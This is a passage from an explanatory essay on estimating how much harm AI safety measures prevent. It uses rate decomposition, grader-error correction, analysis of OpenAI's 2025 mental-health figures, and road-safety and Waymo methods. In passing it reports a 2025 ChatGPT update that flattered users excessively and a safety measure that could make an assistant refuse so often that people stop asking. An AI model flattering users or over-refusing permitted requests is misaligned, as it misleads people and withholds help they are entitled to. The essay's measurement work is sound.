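| Ordinary conversations | 90% → 95% | 10 → 10 | +0.5 | 0 |
| All conversations | 100% | 40 → 20 | −12.5 | −7.5 |

Sensitive conversations' share of use fell by 5 percentage points, which, multiplied by their average rate of 260 per 100,000, lowered the overall rate by 13. The growth in other conversations offset 0.5 of that, so the change in mix accounts for 12.5 of the overall fall of 20. The other 7.5 came from the rate for sensitive conversations, which fell by 100 and is weighted by their average share of 7.5%. Most of the fall behind the press office's claim that the assistant became twice as safe therefore came from an influx of people with harmless questions.

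Taking averages is a convention. The better handling of sensitive conversations would have lowered the overall rate by 10 at the first quarter's mix and by only 5 at the second quarter's, and Kitagawa's formula averages the two figures. She also had a version with a separate term for the interaction between the two changes. Here, that version would give a fall of 15 from mix, a fall of 10 from rates, and 5 added back because the improvement applied to a smaller share of conversations.

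A change in mix can also hide a real deterioration. According to *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024*, yearly dengue cases per 100,000 people rose by about 25 between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024. Higher rates within age groups added 44, but changes in the population's age mix subtracted 19, mostly because children, who catch dengue most often, had become a smaller share of the population. Similarly, if an AI company's new users mostly want help with spreadsheets, the overall rate of harm could rise slowly or even fall while the assistant gets worse for people in distress.

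The formula needs only shares and rates, as Oaxaca and Sierminska note, so a company could publish the split without revealing anyone's conversations. But the result depends on the categories. If the sensitive conversations in the second quarter included fewer people in crisis and more with mild worries, some of the 7.5 also comes from a change in mix, and finer categories would show it. Demographers have extended the method to several factors at once, and the U.S. Census Bureau has a manual for this, *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*. A company could use it to separate the effects of topic, language, conversation length and user age.

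The split does not show what caused either part. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applies the formula to deaths among women and men, also cautions that the split is arithmetic and identifies no mechanism. The invented assistant shows how far a rate part can be from a causal effect. The last section credited the new model with the drop from 40 to 30. But the old assistant would have had a rate of 25 on the second quarter's easier mix, so the new model was worse than the old one, and the change in mix hid this. The measure's effect is still 10 per 100,000, which is more than the whole rate part.

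The safety measure may also have changed the mix of uses. If it made the assistant refuse so often that people stopped asking it sensitive questions, the mix of uses is a mediator, and some of the 12.5 is part of the measure's effect on this assistant.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the company knows which responses are harmful. In practice it relies on a grader, the person or model that labels each response as acceptable or harmful, and at this scale the grader is nearly always a language model. Two numbers describe how good a grader is. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable cases that it correctly leaves alone. If π is the true harm rate and p is the rate the grader reports, then:

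**p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)**

The first term is the harm it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives:

**π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) introduced this correction for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

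Suppose the invented company's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%. It falsely flags about 10 of every 100,000 conversations in both quarters, so the observed rates of 40 and 20 contain about 30 and 10 real detections. Since the grader catches only 80% of the harm, the true rates are about 37.5 and 12.5. The true rate therefore fell by 67%, while the observed rate fell by 50%. The observed drop is smaller because false alarms added the same amount to both quarters, making up a quarter of the flags in the first and half in the second.

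False alarms raise the observed harm rate and misses lower it. Lee and colleagues show that false alarms have the larger effect when the thing being counted is rare. For the hypothetical grader, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 50 per 100,000, and below that the company overstates its harm rate. A safety measure that works well makes harm rarer, so false alarms become a larger share of the cases the company counts as harm, and the measure looks less effective than it is.

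The correction is only as accurate as the two numbers it uses. If the specificity were 99.98%, the second quarter's 20 flags would all be false alarms, and the measure would appear to have eliminated harm. To tell 99.98% from 99.99%, people would have to label tens of thousands of harmless conversations by hand. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians label 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the language model's labels. The model flagged all six risky conversations and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. That is high enough for choosing which conversations a clinician should read, but it means about 840 false alarms per 100,000 conversations, which would obscure a harm rate of 20 or 40.

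The usual error bars leave this uncertainty out, so Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes it. In one of their examples, about 200 hand-labelled cases are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That might be precise enough to compare two models on a difficult test, but it is too wide to measure a harm that occurs in a few conversations per 10,000.

Graders can also miss most kinds of failure. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model grading transaction agents in live use caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds. If such a grader flagged 10% of cases, the true failure rate might be between 29% and 56%, though the paper gives this range only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. If it flagged nothing, evaluators could not put an upper limit on the true rate without having people check.

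A before-and-after comparison also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates in both periods. Lee and colleagues count it as an advantage of this correction that it stays unbiased when the mix of good and bad responses changes, but that holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that reusing one set of error rates for several models depends on this assumption. A new model may well violate it by failing in subtler ways than the old one. If the invented grader's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40% when the new model arrived, the true rate in the second quarter would be 25, and the rate would have fallen by a third instead of two-thirds. The company should therefore have people label fresh samples from both models.

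From here on, the invented assistant has a perfect grader again, so its rates are 40 and 20.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

All of these problems bear on OpenAI's claim, made on 27 October 2025, that an update to ChatGPT's default model led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour in conversations about mental health. OpenAI worked on the update with more than 170 clinicians and reported results in three areas.

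| OpenAI's estimates | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in non-compliant responses, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Failures on a hard automated test | 73% → 8% | 23% → 9% | 50% → 3% |
| Fall in failures on that test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
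| Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The first two rows show how common these conversations are. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some people are counted in more than one column. OpenAI calls the shares initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot because the conversations are so rare.

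The real-traffic figures and the automated test compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. Clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures shouldn't be used to check the 65%. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on a response 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician errs independently and equally often in both directions, 74% agreement means each is wrong about 15% of the time. Such errors would add undesired ratings to both models and make the improvement look smaller than it was.

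The automated test is the easiest to misread. On mental health, failures fell by 89% on the test but by 65% in real traffic. OpenAI built its tests from difficult conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Choosing cases that the old model failed also exaggerates the improvement, because some of those failures will have been bad luck, and a different model of the same quality would get some of them right. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had when it released the August model, failures fell by 44% and 47%.

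The real-traffic figures are therefore the most relevant, but they are also the hardest to check. OpenAI reports only the percentage by which failure rates fell, not the rates themselves. It does not say how many conversations it examined, over which dates, how it selected them, or how often its grader was wrong. Without these details, nobody outside the company can apply Kitagawa's formula or the grader correction. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that the company had chosen its own metrics and had not committed to updating them regularly. OpenAI had cautioned that future measurements might not be comparable with these.

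Even if the 65% is accurate, it doesn't isolate the new model's effect. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to the improved model and the additional safeguards together. Rerouting also changes which conversations the default model receives, so the conversations before and after may differ even within a single category. And the figures describe ChatGPT's responses, not what happened to the people who read them. A writer for the technology newsletter Platformer hoped OpenAI would follow up within a year with data on whether the harms themselves had become less common.

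It is still reasonable to believe that ChatGPT's responses improved, because real traffic, the automated tests and the clinicians' assessments all show large improvements. The exact size of the improvement is much less certain, and so is how much any one change contributed.

### How much growth cancels an improvement

Growth can cancel a cut in the harm rate, as the induced conversations did in the last section. To find the break-even point for any cut, suppose that the number of at-risk conversations grows by a factor of g while their harm rate falls by a fraction c. The total is then multiplied by g × (1 − c), which equals 1 when:

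**break-even growth = 1 / (1 − c)**

Doubling exposure cancels out a 50% cut in harm per use. A 65% cut is cancelled out when exposure grows about 2.9 times, and an 80% cut when it grows fivefold. This break-even point rises steeply as the cut approaches 100%. For mental health, the 89% cut from OpenAI's hard test would offset ninefold growth, so using it in place of the 65% cut from real traffic would greatly overstate how much growth the improvement could offset.

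The relevant growth is in at-risk conversations, which can differ from growth in total use. The invented assistant's conversations tripled, but its sensitive ones grew only 1.5 times, from 10 million to 15 million. The harm rate in sensitive conversations fell by 32%, a reduction that growth of 1.48 times would cancel. Harmful responses in these conversations therefore rose slightly, from 31,000 to 31,500, even though the company could truthfully announce that its overall harm rate had halved that quarter.

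Mengesha and colleagues made a rough estimate of this kind for self-harm conversations with all chatbots in the United States. They assumed that OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users applied to every provider throughout 2024 and 2025. They based the share of bad responses on OpenAI's results for difficult conversations, setting it at 60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8% from October. On these assumptions, at-risk conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the share with a bad response fell by 44%, from 60% to 33%. A 1.8-fold increase in conversations would have offset that drop, so the tripling raised the number of bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million.

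The totals are probably much too high, because the researchers applied failure rates from deliberately difficult conversations to ordinary ones. The direction of change is more believable, though not certain. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in their harm estimates, exposure rose while the rate fell in 59% of simulations, both rose in 10%, and the changes were too small to classify in the remaining 32%. They label a falling rate with rising exposure "mitigating" and take it as a sign that safeguards are working, but safer uses or a better model could produce the same pattern.

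OpenAI's weekly users have grown about 1.5 times since its October 2025 announcement. If at-risk conversations grew by the same factor and the 65% cut lasted, there would now be about half as many non-compliant responses as before the update. If at-risk conversations instead kept tripling every year, as in the estimate for 2024 and 2025, the number of non-compliant responses would have returned to its pre-update level in a little under twelve months.

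## Estimating from past records what would have happened without the measure

In many highly motorised countries, traffic deaths have fallen by about 80% from a peak around 1970. But Elvik (2016) argues in *Why is it so difficult to explain the decline in traffic fatalities?* that it is hard to establish how much of the fall came from road safety policy. Road engineers have the same problem as AI companies. Traffic grows, cars change, and nobody can observe what would have happened last year without a new roundabout. Over several decades, road engineers have developed ways to estimate this from past records, and an AI company with good logs could use them too.

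### Why harm often falls after a measure anyway

Suppose a tutoring app runs on the invented assistant, and its pupils had 22 serious incidents in the first quarter. Similar apps with the same amount of use averaged 10. The company notices and gives the tutoring app a special filter.

Some of those 12 extra incidents probably have lasting causes, such as younger pupils. Others were bad luck, and there is no reason to expect the same bad luck next quarter. The count will therefore tend to fall even if the filter does nothing, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. It happens because the company chose this app for its high count, and high counts are more likely than ordinary ones to include bad luck. The same thing happens when a company introduces a measure after its worst month.

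Chance affects incident counts most when incidents are few. The invented assistant had 40,000 harmful responses in the first quarter, and if they occurred independently, chance would typically move that total by about 200, or half a percent. For deaths, or for serious incidents at one small customer, chance can easily double or halve the count. Large counts can also vary a lot if failures come in clusters, as when a trick for bypassing the safeguards spreads online.

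The *Highway Safety Manual* (2009), a guide for American road agencies, calls a plain before-and-after comparison "naïve" and advises against it. Such a comparison does not correct for regression to the mean or for general trends in crashes.

### The empirical Bayes method

The usual remedy in road safety is the empirical Bayes method, which combines a site's own record with the record of similar sites. Persaud (2018), in *Before–After Evaluations*, calls it the gold standard. According to *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), researchers in England introduced the method in 1981, and Ezra Hauer refined it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

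To use the similar sites, analysts need a safety performance function, which gives the number of crashes to expect at a given amount of traffic. Trafitec's *Road safety on motorways* (2023), a Danish guide, divides motorways into 15 types of segment and has separate functions for the five most common, such as exit ramps. A simple function for an AI product would be:

**expected incidents = a × use^b**

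Analysts fit the constants a and b to data from many similar sites. If b is 1, incidents grow in proportion to use. If b is less than 1, incidents grow more slowly than use, so the incident rate per use falls as a product grows, even if nobody makes it safer.

Sites with the same traffic still differ, because one has a blind corner and another doesn't. The overdispersion parameter, k, measures how much they differ beyond what luck would produce. If μ is the expected count, luck contributes μ to the variance and lasting differences contribute kμ². For the tutoring app, with an invented k of 0.1, the method goes as follows:

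1. The safety performance function gives the number of incidents to expect from similar apps, which is μ = 10.
2. The weight on similar apps is w = 1 / (1 + kμ) = 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.5. This is the share of the variance that comes from luck.
3. The corrected baseline is wμ + (1 − w) × observed = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 22 = 16.
4. Use of the app triples in the second quarter. If b is 1, the company should expect 3 × 16 = 48 incidents without the filter.
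5. In fact 36 incidents follow, which is 25% fewer than 48.

Comparing the raw rates gives a much larger effect. Thirty-six incidents at triple the use is equivalent to 12 at the original level of use, which is 45% fewer than the earlier 22.

| Assumption about the tutoring app (invented) | Incidents expected without the filter | Incidents that happened | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first quarter's rate would have continued | 66 | 36 | 45% |
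| Corrected baseline, incidents proportional to use | 48 | 36 | 25% |
| Corrected baseline, incidents grow with use to the power 0.8 | 38.5 | 36 | 7% |
| Corrected baseline, proportional to use, new model is a quarter safer | 36 | 36 | 0% |

The third row uses a b of 0.8, so tripling use multiplies incidents by 3^0.8, or about 2.4. The estimated effect of the filter is then very small. The *Highway Safety Manual* warns that evaluations are less accurate if they assume crashes rise in proportion to traffic. For an AI product, that assumption could err in either direction. b could be below 1 if later users are more casual and ask for less dangerous things, or above 1 if a popular system attracts more attackers. Comparing large apps with small ones may not settle this, since a small app that grows can differ from one that was always large.

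The last row assumes that the tutoring app received the invented company's new model along with the filter, and that the model alone cut its incidents by a quarter. The company should then have expected 36 incidents without the filter, the same number that occurred with it. To separate the filter's effect from the model's, the company needs similar apps that got only the model.

The result also depends heavily on k. If similar apps differ so little that k is 0.02, nearly all the tutoring app's excess was luck, its baseline is 12, and the filter had no effect. If k is 0.5, the baseline is 20 and the cut is 40%. Even if the company knows that k is 0.1 and b is 1, chance variation in the two counts means the rough 95% interval runs from a cut of about 60% to a rise of about 10%.

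Road engineers reduce this uncertainty by pooling many sites over many years. The *Highway Safety Manual* calls for at least 10 to 20 treated sites, with three to five years of data both before and after the change. It recommends whole years, so that seasonal differences cancel out, and normally leaves out the year of construction. *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) applied the method to 223 cameras installed in Norway between 2000 and 2010 and estimated that they reduced nearby injury crashes by 22%.

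An AI company could pool its business customers in the same way, but few AI models stay in service for three years. Persaud notes that even for roads, the choice of reference sites still needs research. Choosing a reference group is harder for ChatGPT, which has no large family of similar products. An analyst may have to use an outside benchmark instead, as people do when comparing driverless cars with human drivers.

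### A motorway in Norway

*An Empirical Bayes before-after evaluation of road safety effects* (Elvik, Ulstein and colleagues, 2017) examines the conversion of an undivided two-lane road in Østfold county into a divided four-lane motorway. It compares 1996–2002 with 2009–2015, leaving out the six years in between.

| Norwegian motorway | Before | After | Raw change | Estimated effect of the motorway |
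|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 71 | 11 | −85% | −75% |
| Injury accidents | 185 | 123 | −34% | −3% |
| People slightly injured | 403 | 279 | −31% | +5% |

Recorded injury accidents fell by a third after the rebuilding, but Elvik and colleagues estimate that nearly all of that fall would have happened anyway, given regression to the mean and the long-term trend. Elvik and Høye (2022), in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, found that the number of people killed or seriously injured across the country fell by 54.1% over those two decades, and named safer cars and slower traffic among the main causes.

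The effect on deaths and serious injuries remained after the correction. Dividing the 11 casualties by the estimated effect implies that there would have been about 44 without the motorway, compared with 71 in the earlier period. The motorway therefore seems to have made accidents less severe without making them much rarer. An evaluation that counted only accidents would have shown almost no benefit. An AI safeguard could work in the same way. For example, a limit on an agent's spending could reduce the money lost to each mistake without preventing any mistakes.

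### Interrupted time series

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used past records and a comparison of this kind to estimate how much harm a chatbot's safeguard prevented. Some before-and-after studies come close, but researchers don't present them as causal. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appear while people use a chatbot, and compared behaviour between weeks. It treats the differences as descriptive because people's tasks may have changed and participants may have become more aware that the study was about risk. Other researchers have used stronger designs on related questions, such as how users react when a company changes a chatbot.

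One of these designs is the interrupted time series. Analysts fit a trend to the period before an event and extend it past the event as the counterfactual. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) does this with weekly activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, around the release of ChatGPT. For a single series, the model is:

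**Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + error**

Here Yₜ is the outcome in week t, such as the harm rate, and T is the week the measure starts. Dₜ is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The old trend is β₀ + β₁t, β₂ is the jump when the measure starts, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. The estimated effect in any later week is β₂ + β₃(t − T).

Separate terms for the jump and the slope are useful because measures can work at different speeds. A filter should produce a jump on the day a company switches it on, whereas a campaign to ban abusive accounts might change the slope. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used both terms to study daily sentiment and topics in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

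The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. Frequent model updates make this hard to defend. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) gives a timeline for ChatGPT in 2025. In April an update made the default model flatter users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. In August the company released GPT-5, which many users found colder. Altman later said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and would relax the restrictions. An evaluation of OpenAI's October 2025 mental-health update by this method would need a "before" period that either contained at least two different models or lasted less than three months, which is too short to separate a trend from, say, the effect of the school year starting.

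Outsiders may not know when a model has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to five chatbots twice a day. On day 15, the researchers' account with Mistral, a French AI company, moved to a new interface. A "Think" option disappeared the following day, and the chatbot's judgments abruptly became more cautious. Mistral had documented which models the old option used but did not state which model its replacement used. If a safety measure had started that week, an analyst using a time series would have attributed the whole change to the measure. Rates can also drift while the model stays the same, because the mix of uses changes.

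Analysts can relax the assumption by adding control series, which are outcomes that respond to the same outside events but not to the measure. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used as a companion. One was a safety measure. In October 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and heavy legal and regulatory pressure, Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. The researchers estimated how much emotional distress people expressed each day in Reddit communities devoted to each platform and in control communities. They then fitted all the events in one model, so that the estimate for each event also drew on data from events on the same platform or with similar features.

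On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change. This is evidence that such measures can cause harm, though the average probably overstates it. Do and colleagues included an event only if a platform closed, users lost their companion completely, or there was already a documented negative reaction from users, so changes that people accepted quietly were less likely to enter the sample. The study also measured distress per Reddit post, which can rise because unhappy users post more while contented ones stay silent. It did not estimate how many young people Character.AI's restriction protected.

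### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can account for events that affect everyone. The simplest design that uses one is difference-in-differences:

**effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)**

Analysts use the change in the comparison group to estimate how the treated group would have changed without the measure. This assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends. They can start at different levels, so the comparison group doesn't have to be identical to the treated group. The *Highway Safety Manual* cites Hauer's argument that a matching history of crashes matters more than matching traffic or road layout. It recommends testing whether crashes at the two groups of sites rose and fell together before the measure was introduced.

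Suppose the invented company also runs a voice version of its assistant, which gets the new model in the second quarter but not the safety measure. Its harm rate falls from 20 to 15 per 100,000 conversations, while the text assistant's falls from 40 to 20. The formula gives (20 − 40) − (15 − 20) = −15, so the measure seems to have averted 15 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations. This assumes that the new model alone would have lowered both rates by 5 per 100,000. If it would instead have lowered both by a quarter, the text assistant's rate would have been 30 without the measure, and the measure averted only 10. Over 300 million text conversations, the estimates from these two readings of "parallel" differ by 15,000 harmful responses.

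Two quarters of data aren't enough to tell which reading is right. A longer history might be, if earlier model releases had reduced both rates by the same percentage. Road analysts usually compare ratios, which makes sense when a common cause such as traffic growth multiplies crashes everywhere. There is less experience with AI, so it would be sensible for a company to report both answers.

Finding an untreated group is often the harder problem. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed users' access to GPT-4o, so no ChatGPT users were left on the old model to serve as a comparison. Rivals' users could serve instead, but rivals copy successful safeguards. In the invented example, if the voice team copied the measure and its rate fell to 10, both versions' rates would have halved. The proportional comparison would then give an effect of zero, only because the measure had spread. Interference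 between the groups can also bias the estimate. People whom the text assistant refuses may try the voice version and raise its harm rate, which makes the measure look better than it is.

When a company releases a change gradually, it can use customers still on the old version to estimate what would have happened without the change. According to Mistral's release notes, as cited in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, the company moved accounts to the new interface in phases from 14 September 2026. The researchers' account moved on the 27th, so for about two weeks some customers had the new version while others still had the old one. A company that recorded when each account moved could compare the two groups, as long as it had not moved the riskiest or safest accounts first.

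Online communities that set their own rules provide comparisons of this kind. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) studies Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, some of which banned AI-written content. It matches communities that had a ban with similar ones that did not, and compares their weekly activity before and after the ban. Matching helps only with characteristics that researchers can observe. A community may ban AI answers because it has just received many bad ones, and confounding and regression to the mean can then distort the estimated effect of the ban, as they can for road measures.

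### Synthetic control

If no single comparison group follows the treated one closely, analysts can build one from several. The synthetic control method takes a weighted average of untreated groups and chooses the weights so that the average tracks the treated group as closely as possible before the measure. With Y₁ₜ for the treated group's outcome, Yⱼₜ for each untreated group's and wⱼ for the weights:

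**effect at time t = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ**

The weights on the untreated groups are zero or positive and add up to 1. If the weighted average tracked the treated group well for a long time before the measure, analysts assume that it would have kept doing so without the measure. They also assume that the measure did not affect the untreated groups and that nothing else disrupted them.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) applied this method to AI-generated sexual images of people made without their consent. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for them, shut down. The study treated the two events as a single intervention and examined what happened on the message board 4chan and two unnamed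 forums. For each section devoted to AI fakes or to requests for them, it built a synthetic version from the same site's other pornographic sections.

Over the following 23 weeks, activity on all three sites was higher than in their synthetic versions. The deepfake section of the first unnamed forum had 737 more posts a week, the AI section of the second had 103 more, and 4chan's request board had 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the Act and the shutdown moved activity around without suppressing it.

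Displacement alone probably can't explain increases this large. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. It may have been busier towards the end, but the first unnamed forum alone gained more than five times that average. Another possible cause is that image generators were getting better and easier to use. That would raise posting in the AI sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections, so a weighted average of the ordinary sections can't capture it. The paper acknowledges that other causes may remain, yet in places it says outright that the Act caused the increase, a stronger claim than its design supports. It is more convincing as evidence against a large and lasting drop on these three sites.

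The same weakness would affect a synthetic control for a chatbot. An analyst could combine several rival chatbots into a synthetic ChatGPT, but if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, no weighted average of smaller services can match the user numbers of the largest one. Rates per conversation are easier to match, but each rival changes its models on its own schedule, and one major release after the measure takes effect can disrupt the average.

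### Placebo checks

Analysts can test these methods by applying them where the true effect should be zero. If a method produces a large estimate there, a similar estimate for the real measure is weak evidence that the measure had an effect.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this with untreated groups. They pretended that the law had targeted each ordinary section, built a synthetic version of it, and measured how much worse the fit became after April 2025. Of the 27 sections on the first unnamed forum, the fit worsened most for the deepfake section, the real target. If the law had no effect, that section would rank first by chance 1 time in 27, a p-value of 0.037. On 4chan the request board also ranked first, but with only 10 boards in the test, the p-value could not be lower than 0.1. An analyst comparing one chatbot with four rivals could not get a p-value below 0.2, however large the effect.

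Analysts can also test their method with a false launch date. The invented company could run its time-series model as if it had introduced the measure in an earlier week, when it launched nothing. If it regularly found jumps of 10 harmful responses per 100,000 in such weeks, it should not credit the safety measure with a jump of 10. This check is harder for a company that updates its AI models every few weeks, because it has few weeks without a launch.

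The choice of start date also matters because people may react to a measure before it takes effect. On the first unnamed forum, posting began to diverge from the synthetic version in mid-March 2025, more than a month before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a start date of 16 March, a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act, and found nearly the same average gap, 763 posts a week. They could not tell whether users were anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one or responding to something else. An announced safeguard such as Character.AI's could cause the same difficulty. Users had about a month to react before the company enforced it, so a "before" period that includes that month already contains part of the effect.

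The third kind of placebo is an outcome that the measure shouldn't change. For example, there is no obvious reason why a filter for self-harm conversations would reduce bad tax advice. If both fall by a third in the same week, the cause is more likely to be the new model, a change in users or a grader becoming more lenient. Road engineers use a related method when they check whether one type of crash has become a smaller share of all crashes at treated sites. The *Highway Safety Manual* says this method requires no data from untreated sites, which would suit an AI company that updates everyone at once.

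The comparison works only if the measure does not affect the other outcome. A strict self-harm filter might make the assistant more cautious about everything, including tax, and the comparison would then hide a real effect. Other changes should also affect both outcomes similarly. If a new model is much better at arithmetic but no better at recognising despair, bad tax advice will fall for reasons unrelated to self-harm, and the filter will look less effective than it is.

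## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has an outside benchmark that chatbots lack, because people have driven the same streets for decades and American states record their crashes and mileage. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. As with a chatbot, the amount of use, the mix of uses and the software all keep changing while people try to estimate the effect on harm.

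### How Waymo counts the crashes it avoided

Waymo publishes its estimate on a dashboard, using this calculation:

**crashes avoided = miles driven × human crash rate − crashes observed**

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that people driving in the same places would have had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,023 over that distance. Waymo's cars had 0.67 per million miles, or about 182, regardless of who was at fault. That is 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%. There were also 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, with about 3 compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

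The human rate counts vehicles in crashes, because a collision between two cars is one crash but involves two drivers. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Dividing the number of crashes by the total miles driven would give a human rate of 1.9 per million miles instead of 3.3, and a driverless fleet would look much worse by comparison. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that several published studies made this mistake.

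The comparison also has to account for unreported crashes. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, including many minor ones, but human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human rate to include them. If police records contain 68% of injury crashes, the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and the number of injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510.

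The reduction would still be 74%, and Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries. Unreported human crashes therefore affect the size of the estimate considerably, but they can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary between places, so a national figure of 32% may not fit its cities.

### Matching the streets and the hours

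Waymo takes its human crash rates from the counties where it operates, and counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts for where in the county its cars drive, with a method from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, who also work at Waymo. In simplified form:

**human benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in an area × human crash rate in that area)**

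Suppose human drivers have 3 crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 9 in its centre. If a driverless fleet does two-thirds of its driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark should be 7 crashes per million miles, whatever the average for all drivers in the city.

In San Francisco, the adjustment for where the cars drive changed direction as the service grew. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's early testing took place in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars spent more time in dense districts, and the human crash rate for their routes rose to over 30% above the county average. An analyst who used the county average throughout would have been too generous to Waymo at first and too harsh later, so the cars could have seemed to get worse even if they drove equally well throughout.

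The dashboard doesn't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Waymo did match its driving by place, day and hour in a later study, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* reprints the company's post about it. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times on weekends. People do only 1.5% of their driving in those hours, while Waymo's overnight share is four times as large. Waymo estimated that in 127 million miles its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times. More than half of that difference, 189 crashes, was between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

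That is 2.8 crashes avoided per million miles, compared with 3.1 on the dashboard. The two estimates cover different periods and may treat unreported crashes differently, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how matching by hour affects the figure. Matching might be expected to raise it, since Waymo drives so much at night.

### What happened when Waymo drove less in Phoenix

Phoenix accounted for 40% of Waymo's cumulative driverless miles at the end of 2025 and 34% six months later.

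| Waymo's dashboard | Through December 2025 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 271.3 million |
| Share in Phoenix | 40% | 34% |
| Share in San Francisco Bay Area | 31% | 30% |
| Share in Los Angeles | 22% | 25% |
| Share in Austin and Atlanta | 6% (Austin only) | 11% |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.90 | 3.77 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.67 |
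| Injury crashes avoided | 544 | 841 |

This shift matters because human drivers crash much less often in Phoenix. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's cars avoid about 1.4 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.0 in San Francisco. If the company moved cars from Phoenix to San Francisco, they could avoid about four times as many crashes per mile without any improvement in their software.

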